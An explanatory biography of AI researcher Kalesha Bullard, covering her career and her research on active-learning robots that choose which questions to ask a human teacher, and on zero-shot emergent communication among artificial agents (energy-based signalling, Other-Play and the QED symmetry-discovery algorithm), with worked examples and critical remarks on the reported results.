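# Kalesha Bullard: career and research, from robot learning to multi-agent AI

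## Posts, collaborators and service roles

Kalesha Bullard is an artificial-intelligence researcher who studies how machines learn by interacting with others. She completed a PhD in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2019, with research in which people taught a robot household tasks. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta), where she studied learning through interaction between artificial agents. After that she joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a research scientist. Most of the public information about her career comes from speaker biographies, conference pages and her own publications, and a few dates remain uncertain by some months.

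### Agents, rewards and alignment

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a robot that uses a camera to decide which object to pick up from a kitchen counter, and a program that plays cards.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which the designer sets up to be high when things go well. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The training procedure then adjusts it so that actions which tend to lead to high rewards become more likely. What counts is the total over time, which researchers usually write as

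r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total.

Learning is harder with several agents because each agent's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. The others are usually learning too, so a policy that worked early in training may fail later. A setting is fully cooperative if all the agents receive the same reward, and zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The wider class of general-sum settings also includes the common case where interests only partly overlap.

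Agents with identical rewards can still fail to coordinate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and it doesn't matter whether they keep left or right as long as both do the same. Two agents that train together for long enough will settle on one side. If one of them then meets an agent whose training run settled on the other side, they collide. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding with a partner one never trained with. The same problem affects emergent communication, the study of signals that agents invent during training because sharing information earns reward, since these signals are useless with a partner that never learned them.

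Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. This takes work because a reward can leave out part of what people want. For example, a robot rewarded only for a clear kitchen counter has no reason to put the plates in the cupboard instead of the bin. Much of the effort so far has gone into single systems. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. It also offered, with four partner organizations, up to $10 million for technical research on settings with many agents. A year earlier, Bullard had asked in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025) how one might align a collective whose members have different skills and may each have several objectives.

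### Georgia Tech

Bullard was teaching mathematics with Teach for America, a program that recruits graduates to work in schools in low-income areas, when a summer research program introduced her to computer science. Maderer (2017) told the story in *Women of Robotics*, a Georgia Tech feature on ten women in the university's robotics laboratories. By then Bullard was a doctoral student working with a talking robot named Curi. She told Maderer that she used to focus on motivating high school students and was now teaching a robot "how to be an active learner". In the technical sense, an active learner chooses what to ask its teacher instead of taking whatever examples the teacher offers. At the time, she wanted to create a robotic teaching assistant that would learn from the classroom teacher and use what it learned to help instruct the students. The tasks in her dissertation were domestic,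 such as serving pasta and packing a lunchbox.

That dissertation, *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning* (2019), is about robots that decide which questions to ask a human teacher and when. Her adviser was Sonia Chernova, who heads the RAIL Lab, a robotics group at Georgia Tech. Chernova also appears in Maderer's feature, which covers a closely related problem. Nobody can program a household robot in advance with the layout of every kitchen, so the robot has to learn such things where it works, and Chernova hoped that robots could also share what they learned with one another.

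Four other researchers sat on the dissertation committee with Chernova. Charles Isbell was also from Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing. Henrik Christensen was from the University of California San Diego, Maja Matarić from the University of Southern California and Andrea Thomaz from the University of Texas at Austin. The committee approved the dissertation on 17 May 2019, and the title page is dated December 2019. Bullard's later biographies also give 2019 as the year of the PhD.

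Her first known service role came in 2018, before she received her degree, when she was on the organizing committee of a symposium on artificial intelligence and human-robot interaction. The symposium was part of the fall series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The *Proceedings of the AI-HRI Symposium at AAAI-FSS 2018* (2018) gives its theme as interactive learning, in which robots act on their own while modeling people and learning from them. This was also the subject of her thesis. She seems to have served only that year, since the *AI-HRI 2019 Proceedings* (2019) does not list her among the eleven organizers.

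She was an area chair for the 2019 Women in Machine Learning workshop, held in Vancouver on 9 December alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Area chairs oversee the reviewing of a share of the submissions. In a notice to its students, the University of Toronto (2019) described a one-day event with invited speakers, oral presentations, posters and a mentoring session on research trends and career choices.

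### Facebook AI Research and the NeurIPS workshops

Bullard was a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook AI Research by 27 May 2021, when she gave a seminar at Stanford titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*. The month she started at Facebook is not public. Since Georgia Tech, she had moved to studying how populations of agents, including agents that communicate through physical movement, could learn ways of communicating that also work with unfamiliar agents. She saw continuity between the two periods because both concerned agents that learn by interacting with others to reach shared goals.

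In 2020, the selection committee of Rising Stars, a workshop for women who aim at academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science, chose Bullard for that year's group. The University of California, Berkeley hosted the event on 9 and 10 November. According to Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Student is Rising Star in Computer Science* (2020), an article about another participant, 152 women from 68 institutions took part, with 87 mentors. The selectors had considered that participant's academic record, her plans for a faculty career and her work on equity and inclusion. Bullard went into industry research instead of taking a faculty post.

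The other is *Talking to Strangers*, a NeurIPS 2020 workshop on zero-shot emergent communication. Bullard was one of its ten organizers, along with Ossenkopf, Filos and others. Three earlier workshops, from 2017 to 2019, had dealt with how and why communication emerges among agents. The organizers complained that many methods in the field needed very long periods of shared training, whereas people talk to strangers every day, starting from a basic shared language and working out the rest from context.

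The organizers chose an unusual format in which participants split into groups and each group had one hour to write a bot for a communication game. Each bot then played repeated rounds with the other teams' bots in a round-robin tournament. Because teams could not tune their bots to a known partner, they had to guess what strangers would find natural. The organizers reasoned that people are good at this, so having people take the place of the learning algorithm for an hour would show what an algorithm needs. This was more an exercise for building intuition than an experiment, and the schedule listed only a short talk by the winners, with "no thorough analysis yet". The invited talks were less directly related to the game. Ruth Byrne spoke on how people reason about other people's thoughts, Michael Bowling on alternatives to standard game-theoretic ideas of rational play, and Richard Futrell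 on human language as an efficient code.

Also in 2020, Bullard joined the program committee, which reviews submissions, for the first NeurIPS workshop on Cooperative AI. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can find ways to improve their joint welfare, with one another and with people. She was program chair of the second workshop, held on 14 December 2021, which she organized with Edward Hughes of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Noam Brown, also at Facebook. Foerster had also helped organize *Talking to Strangers*.

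On the workshop's own site, Cooperative AI (2021), the organizers divided the subject in two. The first half was about incentives, and how to build agents that do well in general-sum settings while encouraging others to cooperate. Their examples were traffic, where a failure can be disastrous, and bargaining, where both parties can gain. The second half was about people or machines that all want to cooperate but still need common conventions, a shared language and some division of labour, which are hard to establish and maintain. The example was zero-shot coordination, which the organizers considered highly relevant to AI systems that work with people. Bullard's research at Facebook belonged to this second half.

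The workshop also had a mentorship scheme that paired junior researchers, those with less than three years of doctoral study, with senior researchers who knew the subject of the paper they planned to submit. Each mentor was expected to give one or two hours of feedback, according to the call for papers, which Bullard signed on behalf of the committee (NeurIPS, 2021). Any junior researcher could apply, but the organizers would give priority to people from underrepresented groups if there were too few mentors. The organizers were already short of mentors when the call went out, and Bullard used it to ask for more volunteers.

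Bullard moderated the panel, an hour-long live discussion with four people from quite different areas of the field. Allan Dafoe led long-term strategy and governance work at DeepMind and was president of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Fei Fang, of Carnegie Mellon University, combined machine learning with game theory to work on security and sustainability problems. Chris Amato, of Northeastern University, worked on planning and learning for teams of robots, and Elizabeth Adams, then a fellow at Stanford, worked on AI ethics and leadership. Robotics, where Bullard had started, was well represented among the accepted papers. Charles Isbell, a member of her dissertation committee, co-wrote one of them, on robots and people who work side by side.

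### DeepMind

Bullard changed employers around the time of that workshop. According to a speaker biography written while she was the workshop's program chair, she had recently completed the Facebook fellowship and would soon join DeepMind's Multi-Agent team as a research scientist. The fellowship therefore ended between late May and mid-December 2021. The workshop's site lists her at DeepMind, but this doesn't help date the move because the site gives organizers' later jobs. It lists Noam Brown at OpenAI, while the call for papers listed him at Facebook. The next usable evidence is a call for proposals with a deadline of 14 September 2022, in which AAAI (2022) gave her affiliation as DeepMind, London. She probably started well before then.

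That call was for AAAI-23, the AAAI conference held in Washington, DC, from 7 to 14 February 2023. Bullard and Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin were co-chairs for diversity and inclusion activities. The call invited two-page proposals for anything that would help broaden participation in AI, such as student mentoring, outreach in schools or research questions related to diversity. Proposers had to state the activity's objectives, its intended audience, and the funding and volunteers it would need.

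The resulting program, which AAAI (2023) published under the two co-chairs' names, had nine activities over five days. Two of the full-day workshops dealt with Africa, one with how African communities can take part in developing AI and the other with AI's social impact there. A morning session covered face-analysis systems that recognize only two genders. The program also included a mentoring lunch for women and non-binary people early in their careers, a social event by Queer in AI, and a full day on teaching schoolchildren about AI. This role was mainly about who gets into the field, like the one at the Women in Machine Learning workshop and unlike those at the research workshops in between.

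In the latest dated source, a talk on 22 April 2025, Bullard introduced herself as a research scientist at DeepMind. The talk is on the website of FAR.AI, an AI-safety research organization. Chernova's RAIL Lab gives the same job in its list of former members, but the list is undated, and the latest news item on the lab's site is from February 2025. Neither source shows whether she still held the post in late 2026.

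## Doctoral work: robots that choose what to ask

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot by giving it examples. Someone can show a household robot how to serve pasta without writing any code, but what the robot learns depends on which examples the person picks. Bullard's dissertation started from two weaknesses of this approach. Many people who know a task well are poor at teaching it, and in a home where things keep changing, even a good teacher can't keep track of what the robot knows and what it now has wrong. She proposed that the robot estimate where its own knowledge was uncertain and ask about that.

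There was already some evidence that active learning helps. Maya Cakmak, an earlier Georgia Tech doctoral student, had found that robots learned skills from novice teachers more successfully when they asked questions than when they only watched. Chernova had found that a learner that asked for help in a simulated driving task needed fewer demonstrations and had fewer collisions. The kind of question also seemed to matter. In a study reported by Georgia Tech (2012), questions about the features of a task were more closely associated with smooth and productive teaching than questions about labels were. But no one had built a robot that chose between different kinds of question on its own.

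In her thesis, Bullard hypothesizes that a robot learning from a person in a changing environment, with limited time and resources, will learn better if it can ask for several kinds of information and work out what to ask and when.

The robot in these studies already has the movements it needs, but it has to learn concepts. If a recipe calls for a bowl from the cupboard, the robot must work out which object in front of its camera is the bowl and which part of the room is the cupboard, a task researchers call symbol grounding. For each concept, the robot builds a classifier, a program that uses measurements of an object to estimate how likely it is to be, for example, a bowl.

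### Learning a kitchen from examples

In the first study, the robot, Curi, asked no questions. A teacher stood across a countertop from it and demonstrated two recipes. Serving pasta took three steps: moving a pot from the stove to the counter, a bowl from the cupboard and a bottle of sauce from the refrigerator. Serving salad took two steps, moving a bowl and a bottle of dressing. Areas of the countertop stood in for the stove, cupboard and refrigerator. The researchers set up three such kitchens, each with different dishes and a different layout.

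An overhead camera took a picture before and after each step. The program compared the two pictures, assumed that the step involved whichever object had changed most, and added that object to its examples of the concept. It described each object by six numbers, three for color and three for size, and each location by its coordinates. It fitted a probability distribution to the examples of each concept. To find the bowl in a new scene, it picked the object that best fitted the distribution for "bowl", unless even that object was too far from the earlier examples.

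With pasta, most concepts came close to their best accuracy after five or six demonstrations, though two could be enough if they differed a lot from each other. Some errors remained even with more demonstrations. In one kitchen, the program still missed the large red bowl in three of 12 tests after 11 demonstrations. Each time it had ranked the right bowl first and then rejected it, twice because the light made the bowl look too bright and once because the camera overestimated its height.

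Bullard used the salad recipe to test whether this knowledge carried over between kitchens. She trained classifiers on two or five demonstrations per kitchen, then compared them in one kitchen. Those whose training included that kitchen did far better than those trained only in the others, and she concluded that a robot has to learn each new kitchen afresh. This result was likely because the researchers had deliberately changed the dishes and moved the locations. A richer description of the objects might have carried over better. The robot only had to name the object and its destination, without moving anything, and one of the researchers gave all the demonstrations.

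### Asking people which features matter

A general-purpose robot has far more than six measurements available. The next study had 84 for each object, including its weight and color, the angles of the robot's arm joints and the noise level in the room. Most of these are useless for sorting groceries and make learning harder, because the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the room happened to be noisy whenever the robot saw a snack, a classifier trained on few examples might treat noise as a sign of snacks.

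Feature selection means choosing the few features worth using. Automatic methods look for statistical patterns. One common measure, information gain, is

I(Y | f) = H(Y) − H(Y | f)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an object's class and H(Y | f) is the uncertainty that remains once the value of feature f is known. Such methods need data, and a robot that learns from a few demonstrations has little.

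In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz had people choose the features instead. They recruited 30 participants on the Georgia Tech campus and set out real groceries in four classes: produce, snacks, cans and jars, and beverages. Ten people ticked the features they thought useful, and ten crossed out those they thought useless. The other ten first taught by example, choosing three objects from each class, and then ticked or crossed out features. After dropping one person's data, the researchers used each remaining participant's feature choices to train classifiers on images from a public collection, then tested the classifiers on 1,000 other images.

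With 12 training images, automatic selection was not significantly better than using all 84 features. Ticking was significantly better than both (p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries). It also beat crossing out and teaching by example. With 100 images, automatic selection did about as well as ticking and teaching by example, and all three beat using every feature. The researchers had expected people to teach better by example than by ticking, because robot features can be unintuitive, but with little data the opposite happened.

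The p-values look stronger than they should because the tests counted each person's ten training runs as separate observations, so the 100 data points for ticking came from only ten people. The dissertation and the conference paper also name different automatic methods as the baseline for 12 images, but this matters little because no automatic method helped significantly at that size.

A follow-up survey showed that people can give a robot good answers about features only if they understand what the features mean. The researchers asked 48 people to select features for three other tasks: playing Pac-Man, steering a robot through a crowd, and telling fire, smoke and heat reflections apart in thermal images. The majority's choices closely matched the features that earlier work had shown to be useful for Pac-Man and the crowd, but not those for the thermal images, which included the skewness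 of pixel intensities.

### Choosing between kinds of question

Next, the robot had to decide when to ask about features and when to ask something else. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova gave it three kinds of question. A demonstration question asks the teacher for an example of a concept, such as a snack. A label question asks what a particular object is. A feature question asks which features matter for telling the concepts apart, and the robot may ask it only once, since the answer shouldn't change.

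These questions bring in different kinds of information, so their value is hard to compare directly. The researchers' decision-theoretic strategy gets around this by scoring the robot's overall state of knowledge and estimating how each question would change the score. The score is

U(s) = w₁ · ACD(s) + w₂ · CDU(s)

Here, s is the current state, which consists of the estimated probability, for each visible object and each concept, that the object is an example of the concept. ACD, average classifier discriminability, is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities among the visible objects for each concept, averaged over all the concepts. CDU, class distribution uniformity, is the number of examples of the rarest concept divided by the number for the most common one, so it equals 1 when the examples are balanced. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each measure counts.

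At every turn, the program goes through these steps:

1. It lists the possible questions: one demonstration question per concept, one label question per visible object, and the feature question if it is still available.
2. It lists the possible answers to each. For a label question these are the concepts, and for a demonstration question they are the visible objects. There are far too many possible sets of features to try, so for the feature question it uses the set that automatic selection would pick for each concept and treats these sets as equally likely.
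3. It retrains the classifiers as if it had received each answer, and computes the score U(s′) of the resulting state s′.
4. It multiplies each score by the probability of that answer and adds up the results, which gives the question's expected score: EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) · U(s′).
5. It asks the question with the highest expected score, but only if that is higher than the current score U(s). Otherwise it stays silent.

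Suppose a robot is learning two concepts, fruit and snack, and has four examples of fruit and two of snack. Both weights are ½. It can ask what an unfamiliar bag is, which its classifiers rate as 60% likely to be a snack, or it can ask which features matter. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | Imagined answer | Probability | ACD | CDU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
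| None | – | – | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Label | Snack | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Label | Fruit | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Feature | Color and size | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Feature | Weight and texture | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The label question has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.49. The feature question adds no new examples, so the balance stays at 0.50. But it improves both classifiers, and its expected score is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.60, so the robot asks about features. On the next turn that question is no longer available, and a label question has to beat the new, higher score.

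The robot uses the score in place of accuracy, which it can't measure without the correct labels. The score can be misleading because a classifier can separate objects sharply and still label them incorrectly.

Bullard and colleagues tested the strategy on two tasks with the same four concepts: main dish, snack, fruit and beverage. The pack-lunchbox task had 55 objects that kept their form and a limit of 40 questions. The prepare-lunch task had 12 objects and a limit of 60 questions. Some of its objects changed form during the task. Pasta went from box to pot to bowl, and a banana went from bunch to slices. They compared the strategy with six other learners. One used only demonstration questions, one used only label questions, one chose at random, and three followed fixed rules that always put feature questions first.

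In the lunchbox task, the decision-theoretic and rule-based learners leveled off after about 20 questions. The learners limited to one kind of question took about 40 and were still less accurate. Much of this advantage came from the feature question alone. In the prepare-lunch task, the random learner's accuracy jumped whenever it happened to ask about features, and on average it had caught up after about 30 questions. It usually took much longer to ask the feature question in the lunchbox task, where it chose among about 60 possible questions per turn instead of 17.

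When the prepare-lunch scene changed at every turn, the fixed rules did about as well as the decision-theoretic learner's full calculation. When the scene changed only every 20 turns, the decision-theoretic learner was significantly more accurate than all the others after 50 questions (p < 0.05), because it could choose not to ask. In one run it spread its questions over 374 turns and mostly asked soon after something had changed. The others asked at every turn and ran out of questions after 60 turns, when they had seen only three versions of the scene.

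That comparison is fair if only the number of questions is limited, but the winning learner also took six times as long. About 52% of its questions in the slowly changing scene were requests for demonstrations, which take more effort to answer, compared with 13% for the rule-based learners. The score didn't include the teacher's time or effort.

The method is also slow. Based on the steps above, the program has to work through about 100 imagined answers per turn with 12 objects and more than 400 with 55, retraining its classifiers for each answer. Bullard wrote in her dissertation that making this fast enough for a live conversation was an open problem. The experiments avoided that problem by using images collected in advance and simulated readings for the robot's other sensors. One of the researchers played the teacher throughout, so the results don't show how well the strategy would work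 with an ordinary person who gets tired or gives wrong answers.

### Imitating an expert questioner

The last study put the teacher's limits into the score. Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova (2019) presented it at IJCAI, a major AI conference, as *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner*. Their score has seven parts:

U(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₇φ₇(s)

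Each φ (phi) measures one thing the robot should take into account. Four are about learning: the two from the earlier score, how much each classifier's estimates vary between objects, and the gap between the most likely and second most likely label for an object. The other three are about the situation: how much of the question budget the robot has used, how much time is left, and how long it has recently been silent.

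It is hard to say how much extra certainty is worth one more question. So the researchers had an expert do the asking and inferred the weights from the expert's choices, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. The program runs practice sessions with its current weights and adds up each φ over a session. It then adjusts each weight according to

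(expert's average total for φ) − (learner's average total for φ)

The program raises the weight if the expert's total is higher and lowers it if the total is lower, repeating this up to 100 times. Many weights could explain the same behavior, so the researchers used a maximum-entropy version of the method, which matches the expert's totals while assuming as little else as possible about the expert's choices.

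The expert was one of the authors, who gave three demonstrations on the prepare-lunch task. Each lasted 30 turns with a budget of 15 units. A demonstration or feature question used two units, a label question used one, and silence used none. The expert always asked about features within the first five turns, then mostly asked label questions, spreading them out to catch changes in the scene.

The researchers then tested the learner with 40 or 150 turns and a budget of 25 or 500 units, allowing at most one question per turn. The smaller budget allowed roughly 20 questions. The larger one was effectively unlimited, since even a two-unit question at each of 150 turns would use only 300 units. They compared the learner with a standard active learner that asked for a label at every turn, the earlier decision-theoretic strategy, and a version of that strategy with all four learning measures but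 no information about limits.

The new learner was significantly more accurate than all three in three of the four conditions. With a small question budget and plenty of time, it only matched the four-measure version. This exception is serious because saving questions for the right moment should matter most there, and Bullard accepted that it went against her hypothesis that reasoning about limits improves learning under constraints. In a 150-turn sample run with plenty of questions and time, the new learner asked 134 questions, while the two decision-theoretic rivals asked 22 and 9. She attributed its lead in that condition largely to this difference. Asking more when questions are plentiful is a sensible use of the budget, but most people would find that many questions tiresome.

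The weights also worked on the lunchbox task, for which the researchers reported results only under the tightest limits. Both tasks used the same four concepts, so it remained unclear how well the expert's strategy would work on a different kind of problem.

### The teacher as another agent

These results date from before 2020, but getting useful help from people is still an active problem in robotics. Mehta (2025) names combining different types of human feedback as a key challenge for traditional imitation learning in *Robot See, Robot Do*. Candon has shown that robots can influence the feedback people give through the framing and timing of reminders.

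Bullard ended her dissertation with a list of open questions, including one about multi-agent modeling. Her robots estimated which answer a teacher might give, but they did not model the teacher as an agent with habits and limits. She suggested that a robot could work out a person's teaching strategy and use it to judge how informative an open-ended question would be. For example, if someone always picks the most typical snack, asking for a second one will teach the robot little.

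She also wanted robots to work out a person's limits from their behavior, instead of being given those limits as numbers at the start. Someone who keeps checking their watch probably has little time left, and an impatient tone of voice suggests that the robot should ask fewer questions. She thought the difficulty was recognizing such cues and turning them into estimates of time and budget that the algorithm could use.

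## Postdoctoral work: communicating with unfamiliar partners

The robots in Bullard's thesis asked people questions in forms she had designed. At Facebook she studied emergent communication, in which artificial agents start without shared signals and have to invent them.

Researchers usually study this with a referential game. One agent, the sender, sees an intent, such as "come here" or "turn left", and produces a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and has to guess the intent. Both get the same reward, which is high if the guess is right. In most such studies, the signals are abstract symbols that the sender can use without penalty, which game theorists call cheap talk.

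### Why private codes fail

Three equally common intents can be matched to three free signals in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each works perfectly for two agents that both use it. Which one a pair settles on depends on chance events early in training.

If a sender from one training run is then paired with a receiver from another, their codes match only one time in six. On average the receiver gets a third of the intents right, which is no better than guessing. Longer training doesn't help, because each agent already has a perfect score with its own partner and can't improve its score by changing its code.

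### Cheap signals for common intents

*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) proposed a solution based on two facts about the physical world: moving takes energy, and some messages come up much more often than others. Agents that try to save energy should use the signals that take the least energy for the most common intents. An unfamiliar agent trained with the same aim should arrive at the same code without any prior agreement. Bullard and Meier's coauthors were Douwe Kiela, Joelle Pineau and Jakob Foerster.

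For example, take three intents with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three signals that cost 1, 2 and 4 units of energy. Pairing common intents with cheap signals gives an average cost of

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

and the reverse pairing gives

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1

The other four codes cost between 1.9 and 2.9, so there is a single cheapest code. This is true in general if no two intents are equally common and no two signals cost the same. Suppose an intent with probability p has a signal that costs c, while a rarer intent with probability q has a cheaper signal that costs d. Swapping the two signals saves

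(p − q) × (c − d)

which is more than zero. Only the code that matches the two orders exactly leaves nothing to gain from a swap.

A tie in probability or cost makes one of the brackets zero, and the ambiguity returns. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average cost is 1.8 whichever of the two rarer intents gets the signal that costs 2. If instead the signals cost 1, 2 and 2, the average is 1.4 either way. In both cases, strangers that broke the tie differently understand each other only on the most common intent, which comes up 60% of the time.

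Bullard and colleagues tested the idea in a small game with five intents and ten signals, each with its own cost. The intents followed a Zipf distribution, a pattern also found in word frequencies, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The most common intent therefore comes up about 44% of the time and the rarest about 9%.

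With their training partners, agents scored 0.97 whether or not signals carried a penalty. With strangers, they averaged 0.15 without the penalty and 0.58 with it. A receiver that ignored the signal and always guessed the most common intent would score 0.44. The penalty clearly helped, but a score of 0.58 means that many pairs missed the code with the lowest penalty. In a second game, which had 17 signals and many tied penalties, agents paired with strangers scored 0.20 without the penalty and 0.35 with it, both worse than always guessing the most common intent.

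### Signals made by moving

In the main experiments, the sender was a simulated robot arm with four joints that signaled by moving for five time steps. The arm stayed in one place and could only rotate its joints. The receiver got the positions and angles of the joints as numbers, so it did not have to interpret a camera image.

Training minimized a weighted sum of two quantities. The first was the receiver's error,

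−log p(correct intent | movement)

which is zero when the receiver is certain of the right answer and grows as it gives that answer less probability. The second was a measure of energy based on how sharply the joints changed speed. The simulator let the program calculate how a small change in each joint's motion would affect the receiver's error, so it could adjust the sender and receiver together. The researchers also added random noise to the movements. Without it, a pair could have encoded different intents in differences too small for anyone else to notice.

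All the arms learned to communicate almost perfectly with their training partners, and the energy term cut their energy use by several orders of magnitude. But when the researchers paired senders directly with receivers from other training runs, communication broke down, even with unequal frequencies and the energy term.

They then tried an easier test. They froze the trained senders, let a new receiver, the observer, learn by watching 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The observer had not seen these senders before, but it had practiced on others trained in the same way. In one version it saw the whole movement, and in another only the amount of energy used. The researchers also tried pretraining the senders to use little energy for every intent before they learned to communicate.

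The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for senders whose original partners had seen the whole movement:

| Number of intents | Always guessing the most common | Whole movement | Energy only | Whole movement, pretrained | Energy only, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 75 | 97 | 66 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 44 | 37 | 76 | 44 | 70 |
| 10 | 34 | 30 | 61 | 56 | 56 |

Given only the energy value, the observer did much better than guessing, so the senders had learned partly similar codes. But it did not have to work out which feature of the movement mattered. When it had to, in four of the six cases it did no better than always guessing the most common intent. Without pretraining, it beat that baseline only with two intents, by 75% to 67%. With pretraining, it did so only with ten intents, where its score rose from 30% to 56%. The researchers credit pretraining in their introduction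 with the best ten-intent result, 61%, but their results table lists that figure without pretraining.

Performance fell as the number of intents grew, partly because there are so many ways to put them in the wrong order. Five intents have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Many wrong orders also waste very little energy. With five intents, swapping the signals of the two most common wastes about 0.22 units for each unit of difference in energy between the signals, but swapping those of the two rarest wastes only about 0.02. This fits what the researchers saw during training, when the most common intent nearly always kept the lowest energy while the rarest ones kept changing places.

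A wrong order is also hard to correct. To swap two intents, their energy levels have to cross, and near the crossing a receiver that relies on energy can't tell them apart. Training tends to avoid this temporary drop in performance, so a pair gets stuck with a code that works well enough between them but differs from everyone else's.

### Other-Play and known symmetries

An arm can also make many different movements with the same energy, so many physical signals are tied. The team next built on Other-Play, a training method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues, including Foerster, introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

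Their example is a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, since that earns the most. But strangers have no way to agree which of the nine to pull, so they would match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The best choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

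Other-Play finds such choices by using the problem's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabeling the situations, observations and actions that leaves everything important unchanged, including what each action leads to and what it earns. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Ordinary training looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes

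the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabeling. In practice, the program picks a random relabeling for each agent in every round of training. A habit such as "always pull the third lever" stops working, because the partner's third lever may be a different one.

The same method can deal with ties between signals. For example, the intents could again have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but with four signals that cost 1, 2, 2 and 4. The code with the lowest average cost, 1.4, uses the first three signals. Strangers using this code assign the two tied signals the same way half the time, so they understand each other 80% of the time on average. Under Other-Play, the program keeps swapping the two signals that cost 2, so the receiver learns to treat them as the same signal. The sender can use either of them for the second intent but has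 to use the signal that costs 4 for the rarest one. The average cost rises to 1.6, but every stranger understands. This code is better if the improvement in understanding is worth more than the extra 0.2 units.

But someone has to give Other-Play the list of symmetries. That is easy with ten levers and hard with a robot arm.

### Finding the symmetries

In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), Bullard, Kiela and the same three colleagues presented QED, an algorithm that infers the symmetries from trained agents. They reasoned that relabeling an optimal policy by a symmetry gives another policy that is just as good, so separate training runs should end in differently labeled versions of the same solution. Comparing those versions should show which labels are interchangeable. QED finds only the symmetries that cause problems between unfamiliar agents, which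 are the only ones the agents need.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a list that contains only the trivial symmetry, which changes nothing.
2. It trains a set of sender-receiver pairs separately, using Other-Play with the current list. In the first round this is the same as ordinary training.
3. It compares every two pairs and looks for a relabeling that makes one behave like the other. It measures the remaining difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
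4. If the remaining difference is small enough, it adds the relabeling to the list.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when agents do about as well with strangers as with their training partners.

Suppose two signals, B and C, take equal effort to produce. One pair uses B for the second intent and C for the third, while another pair does the opposite. Swapping B and C turns one code into the other, so the swap goes on the list. In the next round, no pair can rely on the difference between B and C.

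The researchers tested QED on the two small games from the year before, with five intents each. The first game had ten signals, each with a different cost. The second had 17 signals, one with the lowest cost and the other 16 in four groups of four, with one cost per group. The scores below measure how much probability the receiver gave to the correct intent, averaged over ten pairs.

| Training method | Different costs: partner | Different costs: stranger | Tied costs: partner | Tied costs: stranger |
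|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, symmetries given | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When all costs differed, keeping only the best 10% of ordinary runs was enough to solve the problem. The game then had only one best code, so the earlier failures came from poor training. With tied costs, even the best ordinary runs produced different codes, and QED did as well as Other-Play did with the correct symmetries. In exchange, QED's agents were slightly less accurate with their training partners, much as the lever players settle for 0.9.

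QED needed both intents with unequal frequencies and signals with unequal costs. In the game with tied costs, its score with strangers fell from 0.93 to 0.20 when all intents were equally common, and to 0.27 when signals had no cost. Signals with no cost are interchangeable, so the algorithm treats them as a single signal, which can't carry any information.

These games were far simpler than the arm experiments. Each signal was a single choice from a short list, and QED could represent a relabeling as a small table. Bullard and colleagues called continuous movement a necessary next step but did not test QED on the arms.

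They also warned that QED depends on good training runs. A slightly worse code does only slight damage in ordinary training, but in QED, a pair stuck on a poor code can lead the algorithm to add a false symmetry to its list. The algorithm might then merge two signals with different costs, removing the difference that strangers need. The arm experiments had shown how often training gets stuck this way.

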